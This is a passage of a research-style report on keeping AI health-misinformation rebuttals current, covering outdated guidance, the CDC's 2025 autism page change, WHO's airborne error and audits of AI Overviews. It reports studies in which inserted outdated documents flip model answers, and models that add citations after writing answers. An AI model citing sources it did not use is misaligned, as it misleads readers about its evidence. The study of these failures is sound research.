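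A constant rate fits the systematic reviews well. It predicts that 22% will need an update within two years, and 23% did. It fits the COVID-19 advice badly, because a rate of 0.564 implies a median life of about 450 days, while the observed median was 739. In McFarlane and colleagues' data, the share of recommendations still in force fell from a half to a quarter in six weeks, between days 739 and 781, which suggests that NICE replaced or withdrew many of them together. An average rate can therefore hide a short period in which much of a collection goes out of date.

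The share of replies affected can also be far higher than the share of documents out of date, because people ask about whatever is in the news. For example, CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* reports that an announcement about autism led to a jump in searches for two drugs. The formula also covers only changes to existing items, so it leaves out rumours about things the collection never mentioned.

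### Models that repeat superseded advice

An old document would do less harm if the model reading it already knew the newer advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested whether models knew about such changes, using 512 questions on which Cochrane, known for its systematic reviews, had changed its verdict. One question was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found too little evidence to judge, and a 2019 review found that they may help a little.

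Eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. There were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would have produced the outdated one a third of the time. The models' F1 scores on the latest verdicts, between 26 and 35 out of 100, were also no better than guessing would suggest. The test is better evidence that these models lacked the information needed to answer than that they were repeating outdated verdicts.

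Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from guidelines that had changed, with both the current and the old advice among the options. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the old advice 25.3% of the time.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because fewer people have cited them so far. Similarly, Vladika and colleagues found that the public training data of the model OLMo 2 contained more mentions of older Cochrane reviews than of newer ones. A model may therefore be weak on changes from the last year or two before its cutoff, even though its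 training data includes them.

Retrieval can make this worse when it returns outdated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added one outdated document, labelled with its year. With the document added, a Llama model got 30% of them wrong, and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document over their memory if the two conflicted, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

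A health agency might well write a similar instruction, since the model is meant to rely on a vetted collection over its own memory. An agency that does this needs to be more careful about old documents than one that lets the model weigh the evidence. However, the documents in the test were single sentences stating a recommended approach, and a full guideline page with its reasons and caveats might affect a model differently.

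Giving a model the new advice doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. Across 1,709 revisions, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but applied it in full in only 77.9%. Typical faults were leaving out a condition or keeping the old strength of a recommendation.

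Many of these partial answers were harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time. But two clinicians who reviewed answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, judged 61 of the 144 partial ones clinically wrong. The researchers always showed the old recommendation alongside the new evidence, so the test can't show whether deleting the old text would have helped.

### Retrieval that takes dates into account

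Ordinary ranking by meaning takes almost no account of a document's age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions get nearly identical scores because their wording is so similar, and the software may return either. VersionRAG, a system that records which document replaced which, reached 90% accuracy on a test of such cases, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

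Giving extra weight to newer passages is simpler, but it can promote a recent page that doesn't answer the question. *FRESCO* (2026) tests ranking models for this problem by mixing current but uninformative passages with informative but outdated ones. Its facts come from Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how well the models handle medical advice.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ranking documents by both relevance and date, using sets of one current document and two outdated ones. This reduced errors caused by old documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could make the ranking favour old documents. Web pages often have misleading dates, for instance when a site shows today's date on a page written years ago.

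Even when a document is correctly dated, the model must still work out whether its advice applies. In another test, Ahmed and colleagues kept an old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. The date had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An agency that keeps superseded passages could therefore gain a lot by attaching a note to each one, such as "replaced on 3 March".

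One reason to keep some outdated guidance is that people often repeat advice that was once correct, and a good rebuttal explains that it has changed. Models are poor at recalling the earlier advice. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 what an earlier guideline had recommended, it was right only 37.7% of the time from memory, and a set of search tools raised this to 51.9%. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) selects medical abstracts from different years, which might help with such rebuttals but would also give the model more outdated advice.

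### A false Covid rumour in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Viral video does not show new strain of Covid found in Northampton*. By then the video was already viral, and the UK Health Security Agency had said it had not been notified of a new strain anywhere in the country. The table shows what three kinds of system could have found at each stage, assuming staff refresh the vetted collection on the first of each month.

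| Stage | Vetted collection | Live search of official sites | Open live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video spreading, before 9 November | General facts about Covid strains | No announcement of a new strain | The same, plus any posts repeating the claim |
| 9 November, after the fact-check | Unchanged | The agency's denial, but only if it also appeared on an official site | Full Fact's article, with the denial |
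| 1 December, next refresh | The denial, if someone chose to add it | As above | Full Fact's article |

Before the fact-check, no system could have cited a direct denial. Live search still had an advantage, because finding no announcement on an official site that day is weak evidence against the rumour. A copy of the site from 1 November could not provide even that, since it predates anything announced on the 5th. A careful reply based on the vetted collection could have explained how scientists identify new strains and given the date of the collection's latest information.

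Once Full Fact had published a specific answer, open search could find it 22 days before the monthly refresh of the vetted guidance. Those three weeks probably covered most of the period when people wanted an answer.

Full Fact's *No, Covid stats don’t indicate it’s ‘officially back’* (2026) addresses an August video that falsely claimed a huge rise in Covid cases over the past week might mean new lockdowns. Refuting it required that week's figures, which even a month-old collection of vetted guidance would have lacked unless it took in new statistics automatically. By contrast, CEDMO's *Measles threat downplayed in posts misrepresenting vaccine safety* (2026) addresses a recurring claim that the measles vaccine is linked to more deaths than measles itself. Large safety studies show that serious harm from the vaccine is rare, and a model could have used a collection containing those studies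 to answer the claim at any time.

A real outbreak is likely to produce all of these kinds of claim at once. *Distrust, misinformation have fuelled disease outbreaks around the world this year* (Seale, Middleton and Islam, 2026) discusses outbreaks of Ebola, hantavirus and diphtheria. Official bodies may also say very little. According to the headline of CIDRAP's *Tylenol misinformation drew outsized TikTok views*, public health agencies "largely stayed silent". In such a case, a system that relies only on agencies could go without an answer indefinitely.

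### Why the newest source is often wrong

Newer medical evidence is often no better than older evidence, though the case for live search assumes it is. The first report of a finding is usually a press release, a conference talk or a preprint (a paper that journal reviewers haven't yet assessed). Trials with positive results also tend to appear sooner than trials that found nothing, which makes treatments look better at first than they are. Testing the data repeatedly as it accumulates also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test a useless treatment five times this way, each time with the usual 5% risk, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%.

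The verdicts of even careful reviews change in both directions. Of the 512 changed verdicts that Vladika and colleagues counted, 237 went from "not enough information" to a firm answer, 160 went from a firm answer back to "not enough information", and 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted". Because nearly a third of the changes in Cochrane's verdicts replaced an answer with uncertainty, a single new study deserves much less confidence than a review.

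On a stable subject, most reports that contradict the guidance will not change it. Suppose one recommendation in ten changes each year, and each recommendation attracts two contradictory reports a year (an invented figure). Only about one report in twenty would then be the start of a real change. In an outbreak with six changes a year, the same two reports would be more likely to be right than wrong, and waiting for official confirmation would do more harm.

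*META-RAG* (2025) sensibly limits the influence of novelty. It scores medical papers from 1 to 7 by type of study and adds at most one point for being recent. At this stage of the ranking, a new paper can therefore overtake an older one of similar strength but not a much stronger one. The system then assesses each paper's methods separately. A rebuttal could also mention an early report without endorsing it and add that official advice hasn't changed.

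### Living guidelines and scheduled re-indexing

A living guideline shortens the wait for official advice because its writers can update one recommendation at a time, without waiting to revise the whole document. For COVID-19, NICE searched for new evidence every week and checked the progress of relevant trials every month. It could update a recommendation in response to a new study, a change in the law, a drug safety warning or a shift in how severe the disease was.

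Updating every recommendation as new evidence appears, as living guidelines do, would be too much work. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* sets out the usual conditions for treating a recommendation this way: the question is important, the evidence is uncertain, and new evidence that could change the advice is expected. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* describes a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy whose writers expected some advice to need updating within two years but lacked the sustained funding for a living version. A guideline on childhood constipation from the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition and its North American counterpart advises commissioning an update within three years so that it appears within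 five.

Scheduled re-indexing shortens a different delay, the one between an agency changing its guidance and the system updating its copy. Every night or week, software compares each document with the version on the agency's website. It replaces passages that have changed, recalculates their embeddings and removes anything the agency has withdrawn. This costs little, and the collection remains vetted because people still choose the sources. Someone should review large changes, since a website redesign can cause the software to wrongly classify hundreds of documents as withdrawn.

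Re-indexing can't make up for slow publication. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update after something prompted it, which is fast for a guideline. If *D* is that delay in years, the share of items out of date becomes:

1 − e^(−*rD*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

In the invented outbreak, where *r* is 6, a 29-day delay raises the share of guidance that is out of date from 6% to about 41% with weekly re-indexing. Re-indexing every night would lower it only to 38%. When *r* is 0.1, the same delay adds less than one percentage point. Re-indexing is therefore nearly enough for stable subjects, but a fast outbreak also needs a quicker source, such as the agency's press statements or a live search.

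### Measuring recency

None of the studies of health rebuttals described so far measures how quickly a system reflects changes in guidance, although Anik and colleagues added live search to keep up with such changes. A perfect summary of an outdated passage would get full marks on the measures Feldman and colleagues used.

Ahmed and colleagues' test suggests a better score: how often a system gives the old answer while it is still valid, minus how often it gives that answer after the change. A system that gave the old answer 95% of the time before a change and 20% afterwards would score 75. A system that gave the old answer just as often after the change would score zero, as would one that had dropped it before there was good reason to.

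To apply this to rebuttals, researchers could choose posts about advice that an agency is due to revise and run every system on them daily, saving the retrieved evidence each time. They could then plot each system's score against days since the change to show how long it lags. The posts should also include some about preprints and press releases that contradicted official advice and later proved wrong, because otherwise a system that accepted every new report would score best.

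## When official health guidance is disputed or wrong

Refreshing a vetted collection helps only if the new version of a page is at least as good as the old one. An agency can publish a mistake or replace sound advice with worse advice, and software that copies official pages every night will copy the error within a day. Agencies can also contradict one another, which leaves a system that treats them all as authoritative without an answer. Since November 2025, both problems have affected official US advice on vaccines.

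### What the CDC changed

In the 30 December 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines*, CDC told parents that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient.

The agency replaced this text on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. The first key point on the CDC page now calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not excluded a role for vaccines given in infancy. The second is that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

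The CDC kept one old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", on the page with an asterisk. In April 2026, the agency said in a footnote that it had done so because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a doctor who had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after securing a promise about such statements, as KFF Health News recounts. The CDC edited the page again in July 2026 to appease Cassidy, who still objected, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). By September, the CDC had replaced the footnote's explanation with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but the main text was the same as in April.

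Retrieval software could easily mishandle this layout. Feldman and colleagues' system splits documents at their headings and attaches each heading to the text below it. From the CDC page, it would give the model a passage that contradicts its heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism*". The asterisk's footnote is at the bottom of the page, so it would probably end up in a different passage.

The collection might also contain official pages with the opposite message. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reports that, after the change, other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still said studies show no link between vaccines and autism.

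### The agency's reasons and the objections

The CDC cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

For some vaccines given in a baby's first year, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the CDC's scientific argument relies on official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the CDC accepts that reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but objects that the studies were all observational and that many had serious flaws.

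Medical and autism organisations rejected the new text within days. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), said in a statement that the CDC had changed the site "to promote false information" (Patient Care Online, 2025). AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) cites nearly three decades of research, including dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people.

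The critics have a much stronger case. A review that finds too few studies of one vaccine has not found evidence of harm. No study can completely rule out an effect; it can only show how large an undetected effect could be. The campaign group Voices for Vaccines, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), cites a 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children that found no more autism among those who had the MMR vaccine. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so an increase of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with the result.

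The CDC is right on the narrower point that researchers have studied MMR much more thoroughly than any other individual infant vaccine. A good rebuttal can concede this and add that the old CDC page cited a 2013 study of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt an immune response. In that study, children with autism had received the same total amount of antigens from vaccines as children without it.

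### Vaccine schedules that no longer agree

Federal and professional advice has also diverged on which vaccines children should have. In January 2026, the CDC changed its childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's and stopped recommending that every child get some vaccines, including those against flu and rotavirus. The AAP continued to recommend both as routine vaccines.

Techdirt, a blog strongly opposed to the change, says the official reason was to match the vaccine schedule of a successful peer country, Denmark. It objects that Kennedy bypassed the normal scientific process and that the United States and Denmark differ too much. A Danish official had pointed out that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. West Coast states also objected, according to a headline listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

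The AAP and others sued, and in March a federal court temporarily blocked the changes, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. The administration appealed. On 10 August, President Trump signed an order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called on parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. In *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, Seitz and Armour (2026) report that the health department said the order built on its January reassessment, and that the White House did not answer their questions about the research behind the president's views.

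Suppose someone posts that "the government no longer recommends flu jabs for every child". That claim was correct in January but doubtful after the court's order in March, and a careful system would have had to check it again in August. A reply needs to give the date and name the body whose advice it describes.

A vaccine schedule depends partly on judgements about costs, access to doctors and how common a disease is, so two competent bodies can reasonably recommend different schedules. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, with the same answer in Denmark and the United States. A system that treats disputes about schedules and about autism alike will either present the settled question of autism as open or present one body's schedule as the only possible one.

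### A chatbot limited to government sources

Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 with the slogan that it turns "29,000 websites into one". For now it is mainly a chatbot that bases its answers on official government sources. Legum (2026) writes in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. In effect, the chatbot relies on a very large set of approved sources with a single owner.

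The following day, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, by Céline Gounder, a doctor and the network's medical correspondent. She asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

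One person's 37 questions at launch are a spot check and can't establish an error rate. If the chatbot accurately summarised the CDC's autism page, its answer would still be medically misleading. It could give a better answer by using an official page that nobody had changed yet. The design excludes the AAP and WHO, so the chatbot's sources provide no outside check.

The chatbot contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then soon stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation about interference, and Legum calls it censorship. The chatbot still debunked other claims by the president. A large government archive contains plenty of material that contradicts the people in charge, but they can still decide which questions the chatbot will answer.

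There is little evidence on how other chatbots have responded to the CDC's change. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five chatbots that included vaccine questions, but the researchers ran it in February 2025, nine months before the change. All four chatbots in Siebielec and Raciborski's vaccine quiz still did well four months after the change. This is reassuring about vaccines in general, but a broad quiz can't isolate the influence of one page.

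The tests of outdated guidance described earlier treated the newest recommendation as correct, so they don't fill this gap. A researcher could give a model the 2024 CDC page, the current page, or both, ask whether vaccines cause autism, and count how often its answer changes. The results would show how often the model follows an official page that conflicts with the wider evidence.

### When WHO ruled out airborne spread

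An agency can also be wrong in good faith. On 28 March 2020, WHO tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech.

WHO had reasons for this view. In a scientific brief from the same week, it noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. Infection-control specialists also tended to reserve the word "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which can spread over long distances in fine particles.

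The evidence was too weak to justify the word "FACT". Most known infections happened between people who had been close together, but that was compatible with either route, because fine particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out. In July 2020, 239 scientists publicly urged health bodies to recognise airborne spread. WHO revised its public advice in April 2021 to include airborne particles in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms, and began using the word "airborne" in that advice in December.

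A rebuttal system that relied on WHO guidance in April 2020 would have contradicted people who were right, including anyone who recommended opening windows because the virus was airborne.

WHO was more cautious in its brief than in its tweet, accepting that airborne spread was possible during certain medical procedures. An agency building a collection should therefore prefer technical documents to slogans and social media posts, and the system needs to preserve any uncertainty in those documents. In March 2020, "WHO has not found evidence of airborne spread" would have been a defensible reply, but "the virus is not airborne" would not.

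### Misinformation defined by agreement with agencies

These changes also affect the data researchers use to build and test rebuttal systems. Anik and colleagues' labelling guide defines health misinformation as any health claim that is false, misleading or unverified, or that goes against established research, official guidelines or bodies such as WHO, the CDC and NIH.

The definition works while those sources agree. The table compares three invented posts with the two versions of the CDC page.

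| Post | CDC page, December 2024 | CDC page since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" | Agrees | Contradicts |
| "Studies haven't ruled out that vaccines cause autism" | Contradicts | Agrees |
| "Vaccines cause autism" | Contradicts | Goes further than the page |

If annotators relied on the CDC alone, the labels on the first two posts would swap, even though the posts and the evidence were the same. If a post could be labeled misinformation for contradicting any one listed source, both posts could qualify, since the first contradicts the CDC and the second contradicts the bodies that consider the question settled.

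The CDC's change did not affect the original labels, which predate it. The guide also gives annotators some protection against errors in official guidance, because it lists established research as a standard and instructs them to check uncertain cases against fact-checking sites such as Snopes. But it doesn't specify which source takes priority when sources disagree. The researchers' alternative prompt for their model doesn't specify this either, and instructs the model to adhere to "medical consensus from WHO/CDC/NIH".

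The dataset is mainly about COVID-19, HIV and flu, so it may contain few posts about the autism dispute. It probably contains some, though, because the researchers' search terms included "autism" and "vaccine", and the Reddit communities they searched included r/vaccineautismevidence.

Even a few reversed labels could change a system's score by more than the difference between two systems. Suppose a test marks answers against agency pages, and the agencies have since reversed their conclusions on 5% of its claims. A system that kept giving the same answers would lose up to five points when the answer key was updated. By comparison, Anik and colleagues' full system beat a model without retrieval by three points.

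A dataset whose labels were fixed when it was annotated in April 2020 would still mark "COVID-19 is airborne" as false. To avoid this, researchers could record the source, date and evidence behind each label, and report results with and without the disputed claims. When an agency changes its page, someone can then review the affected labels and decide whether the new position is better supported.

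### Remedies and their weaknesses

Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This advice is usually sensible, but it would not exclude the CDC's page. The remedies below would have helped to very different degrees in the two cases.

| Remedy | CDC on autism, November 2025 | WHO on airborne spread, March 2020 |
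|---|---|---|
| Compare several authorities | Exposes the dispute at once | Helps little, since the CDC also emphasised droplets |
| Keep dated copies | Provides the earlier, sounder page | Provides nothing better |
| Cite the studies | Strong evidence on MMR, less on some other vaccines | Few direct studies to cite |
| Show the disagreement | May make a settled question look open | Gives a fair picture of the uncertainty |
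| Search the live web | Finds the criticism within a day | Finds sound objections among many rumours |

Consulting several health authorities helps only if they reach their conclusions independently. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and NIH all answer to the same health secretary, so their pages are not three independent opinions. WHO, the AAP and health agencies in other countries are better checks on the CDC. WHO's own 2025 review found that vaccines do not cause autism, according to Voices for Vaccines. But even independent bodies often rely on the same few studies, as they did early in the pandemic, and can make the same mistake.

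The choice of bodies will also be controversial. The AAP, for instance, is suing the health department over the vaccine schedule. Many Americans also doubt that official sources are neutral. In a KFF poll, only 38% of US adults were confident that federal health agencies would base decisions on science, and 34% that they would act independently. Including another body's guidance in a reply may therefore make it more convincing as well as more accurate.

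With dated copies, a reply can include what an agency used to advise and when that advice changed. The copies also show whether the evidence changed along with the conclusion. The four reviews that the CDC quotes on infant vaccines had all appeared by 2021, before the agency published its December 2024 version, and both versions cite the 2012 review. WHO, by contrast, changed its position after a year of new research.

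Software could compare the old and new reference lists and hold back any page whose conclusion had changed without substantial new evidence. Staff would then decide which version to use. This would catch some changes made for political reasons, but it would also delay corrections when an agency admits that it misread old studies.

Citing the underlying studies makes a reply less dependent on any agency, but raw evidence is easy to misread. In an example from Voices for Vaccines, Kennedy claimed that the hepatitis B vaccine was studied only briefly. The package inserts do describe four or five days of monitoring, but that was for short-term reactions such as soreness, and the same inserts describe follow-up of nine to 18 months. A system that retrieved only the passage on short-term monitoring would have a primary source that seems to support the false claim.

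Selective citation can mislead in the same way. The CDC acknowledges that a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but then picks out one result from the study's supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium for children born between 2007 and 2018. False positives become more likely as more subgroups are compared. If there is no real effect, 20 independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. A systematic review is usually a better source for a rebuttal than a single study, and much better than a single figure from one.

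**Showing the disagreement** suits vaccine schedules, because parents need to know that the federal government and their child's doctor may recommend different things. For factual claims, this approach can create false balance. The chatbot audit found this problem in answers that hedged in ways that put scientific and non-scientific information on an equal footing, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. A reply about autism can avoid false balance by first saying that large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It can then mention that the CDC has questioned this since November 2025, and that the AAP and WHO consider the evidence sound. Leaving out the CDC's position would be a mistake, because the person who posted the claim may well reply with a link to the CDC's page.

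Live search is the quickest way to discover that a trusted page has become controversial. By 20 November 2025, a day after the change, a search could have found the AAP's statement and an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the CDC now contradicted a longstanding scientific conclusion. Four days later, History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* carried an editorial note about the change, but dated it a day too early. The same search could have returned posts by anti-vaccine groups celebrating the new page. Controversy alone doesn't show who is right, since even sound advice on vaccines is constantly attacked.

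Search results are therefore more useful for flagging disputed guidance than for replacing the collection. Software could search regularly for news about each important page and suspend a passage when recognised medical bodies dispute it. A staff member would then have to choose between the old page, the new one and an outside source. Staff at a government agency may not be free to reject their own government's page, so an agency that wants this protection would need to have people outside its chain of command decide.

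## Do answers follow the sources they cite?

The arguments for vetted guidance and for live search both assume that retrieved text shapes the model's answer. The sceptical view is that, on familiar health questions, the model mostly writes what it learned in training and adds links that look suitable. If that is right, a health agency could withdraw a disputed page without changing its chatbot's answers.

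Some earlier results fit this view. Anik and colleagues' model had the same accuracy score with no retrieval as with search, and Zhao and colleagues found no gain from search on questions about pancreatic cancer. But equal scores don't prove the answers were the same, since search could have corrected some and introduced errors in others. A recent audit of Google's AI Overviews looked more directly at how answers relate to their sources.

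### The audit of AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by its Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The questions and the doctors' marking criteria came from HealthBench. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and the overviews averaged 283 words.

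The researchers first compared the overviews' sources with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, although an overview with any sources had 8.5 on average. They also leaned towards commercial health publishers:

| Site | Share of top five results | Share of overview citations |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.1% | 12.5% |
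| Cleveland Clinic | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Mayo Clinic | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| NHS (UK) | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| WebMD | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Healthline | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The cited pages scored slightly lower than the ordinary search results on four of six standard criteria for health websites. About 59% of cited pages had an identifiable expert or institution behind them, compared with 64% of ordinary results. Part of the difference may arise because an overview cites more than five pages, so it has to go beyond the best-known hospitals.

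Other studies have judged the cited sources more favorably. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's health citations came mainly from established institutions, with less than a quarter from commercial and professional practice sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews on trending subjects, mostly sport and entertainment, and found that the cited sites were more credible than the full first page of search results. But half of the links on those first pages went to social media and similar sites. When Xu and colleagues looked only at the first three links, the ordinary results were slightly more credible, which is closer to what Agnoli and colleagues found.

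### Whether the links supported the statements

Agnoli and colleagues then divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, treating each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They could check about half of them against a cited page:

| Kind of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, with a clear result | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |
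| Cited, but unresolved because a page was unreadable | 10.9% |

A classifier called HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements in the first row as supported by the cited pages. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that was not on any of the cited pages.

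Uncited statements make answers even harder to check. Excluding unresolved statements, about 40% of the factual statements had a link that supported them (0.567 × 12,175 out of 17,171).

### How accurate the overviews were

GPT-4.1 marked each overview against the doctors' criteria, awarding 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores make the overviews look more error-prone than they were, because 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. The doctors had also written their criteria for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than overviews. In emergencies, 94.9% of overviews referred people to care with suitable urgency.

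For 2,065 overviews, the doctors' criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The most worrying figure is that 22.2% of these overviews contained at least one such claim. This rate doesn't apply to all health searches, since doctors probably named errors where they expected them. But it shows that a general check can miss many such errors, because 93.4% of overviews passed a broader test for factual errors.

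### Accuracy was unrelated to grounding

Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 320 overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Imprecise measurement can hide a real relationship. There were only about four checkable statements per overview, and both the classifier and the marker made mistakes. A standard approximation for the effect is:

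observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Measurement error could hide a slight relationship, but probably not a strong one. If each measure had a reliability of only 0.5 (an invented figure), the observed correlation would be half the true one. The top of the confidence interval was 0.05, so the true correlation would be at most about 0.10. Agnoli and colleagues did find a weak correlation of 0.06 when they kept only short, single questions.

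The comparison with uncited overviews is weaker evidence, because the two groups answered different questions. Google left out citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions and 6.4% of low-risk ones. High-risk questions included the emergencies, on which overviews scored best, so their larger share may have raised the uncited group's scores. An overview without links may also draw on pages that Gemini retrieved.

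Scores also had little relation to the quality of the cited pages. The correlation was 0.10 using one set of website criteria and −0.05 using the other.

### Three possible explanations

Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so following them closely would not make an answer more accurate.
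- Gemini may rely more on its memory than on the pages.
- Gemini may write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match it.

The researchers could not tell whether Gemini's advice came mainly from memory or from the pages it retrieved. They point out that this would require comparing its advice with and without retrieval. If the answers hardly changed, Gemini would be relying mostly on memory. A large change with no gain in accuracy would mean that the pages shaped the answers but were no better than memory.

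Researchers could also test whether citations were added after the answer was written by removing only the cited page and checking whether the same sentence reappears with a different link. Outsiders can only approximate these tests because Google runs AI Overviews on a custom version of Gemini.

Some evidence suggests that other models add citations after the fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model actually used. They call adding a plausible source later "post-rationalisation" and estimate that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

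Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five passages. The researchers copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

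The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models trained to search by rewarding correct answers, and these did no better. The experiment shows that shared wording can lead a model to cite a source. It doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory, because the model may have read the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong label. The models were also small, and the questions weren't about health.

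### Why a false page can still change the answer

A single harmful page cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions from 88.9% to 37.7%. This is compatible with models answering mostly from memory, because retrieved text can only change an answer when it differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

Let *d* be the share of questions on which the retrieved page and the model's memory give different answers, and *f* the chance that the model follows the page when they do. The share of answers that retrieval changes is then:

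*d* × *f*

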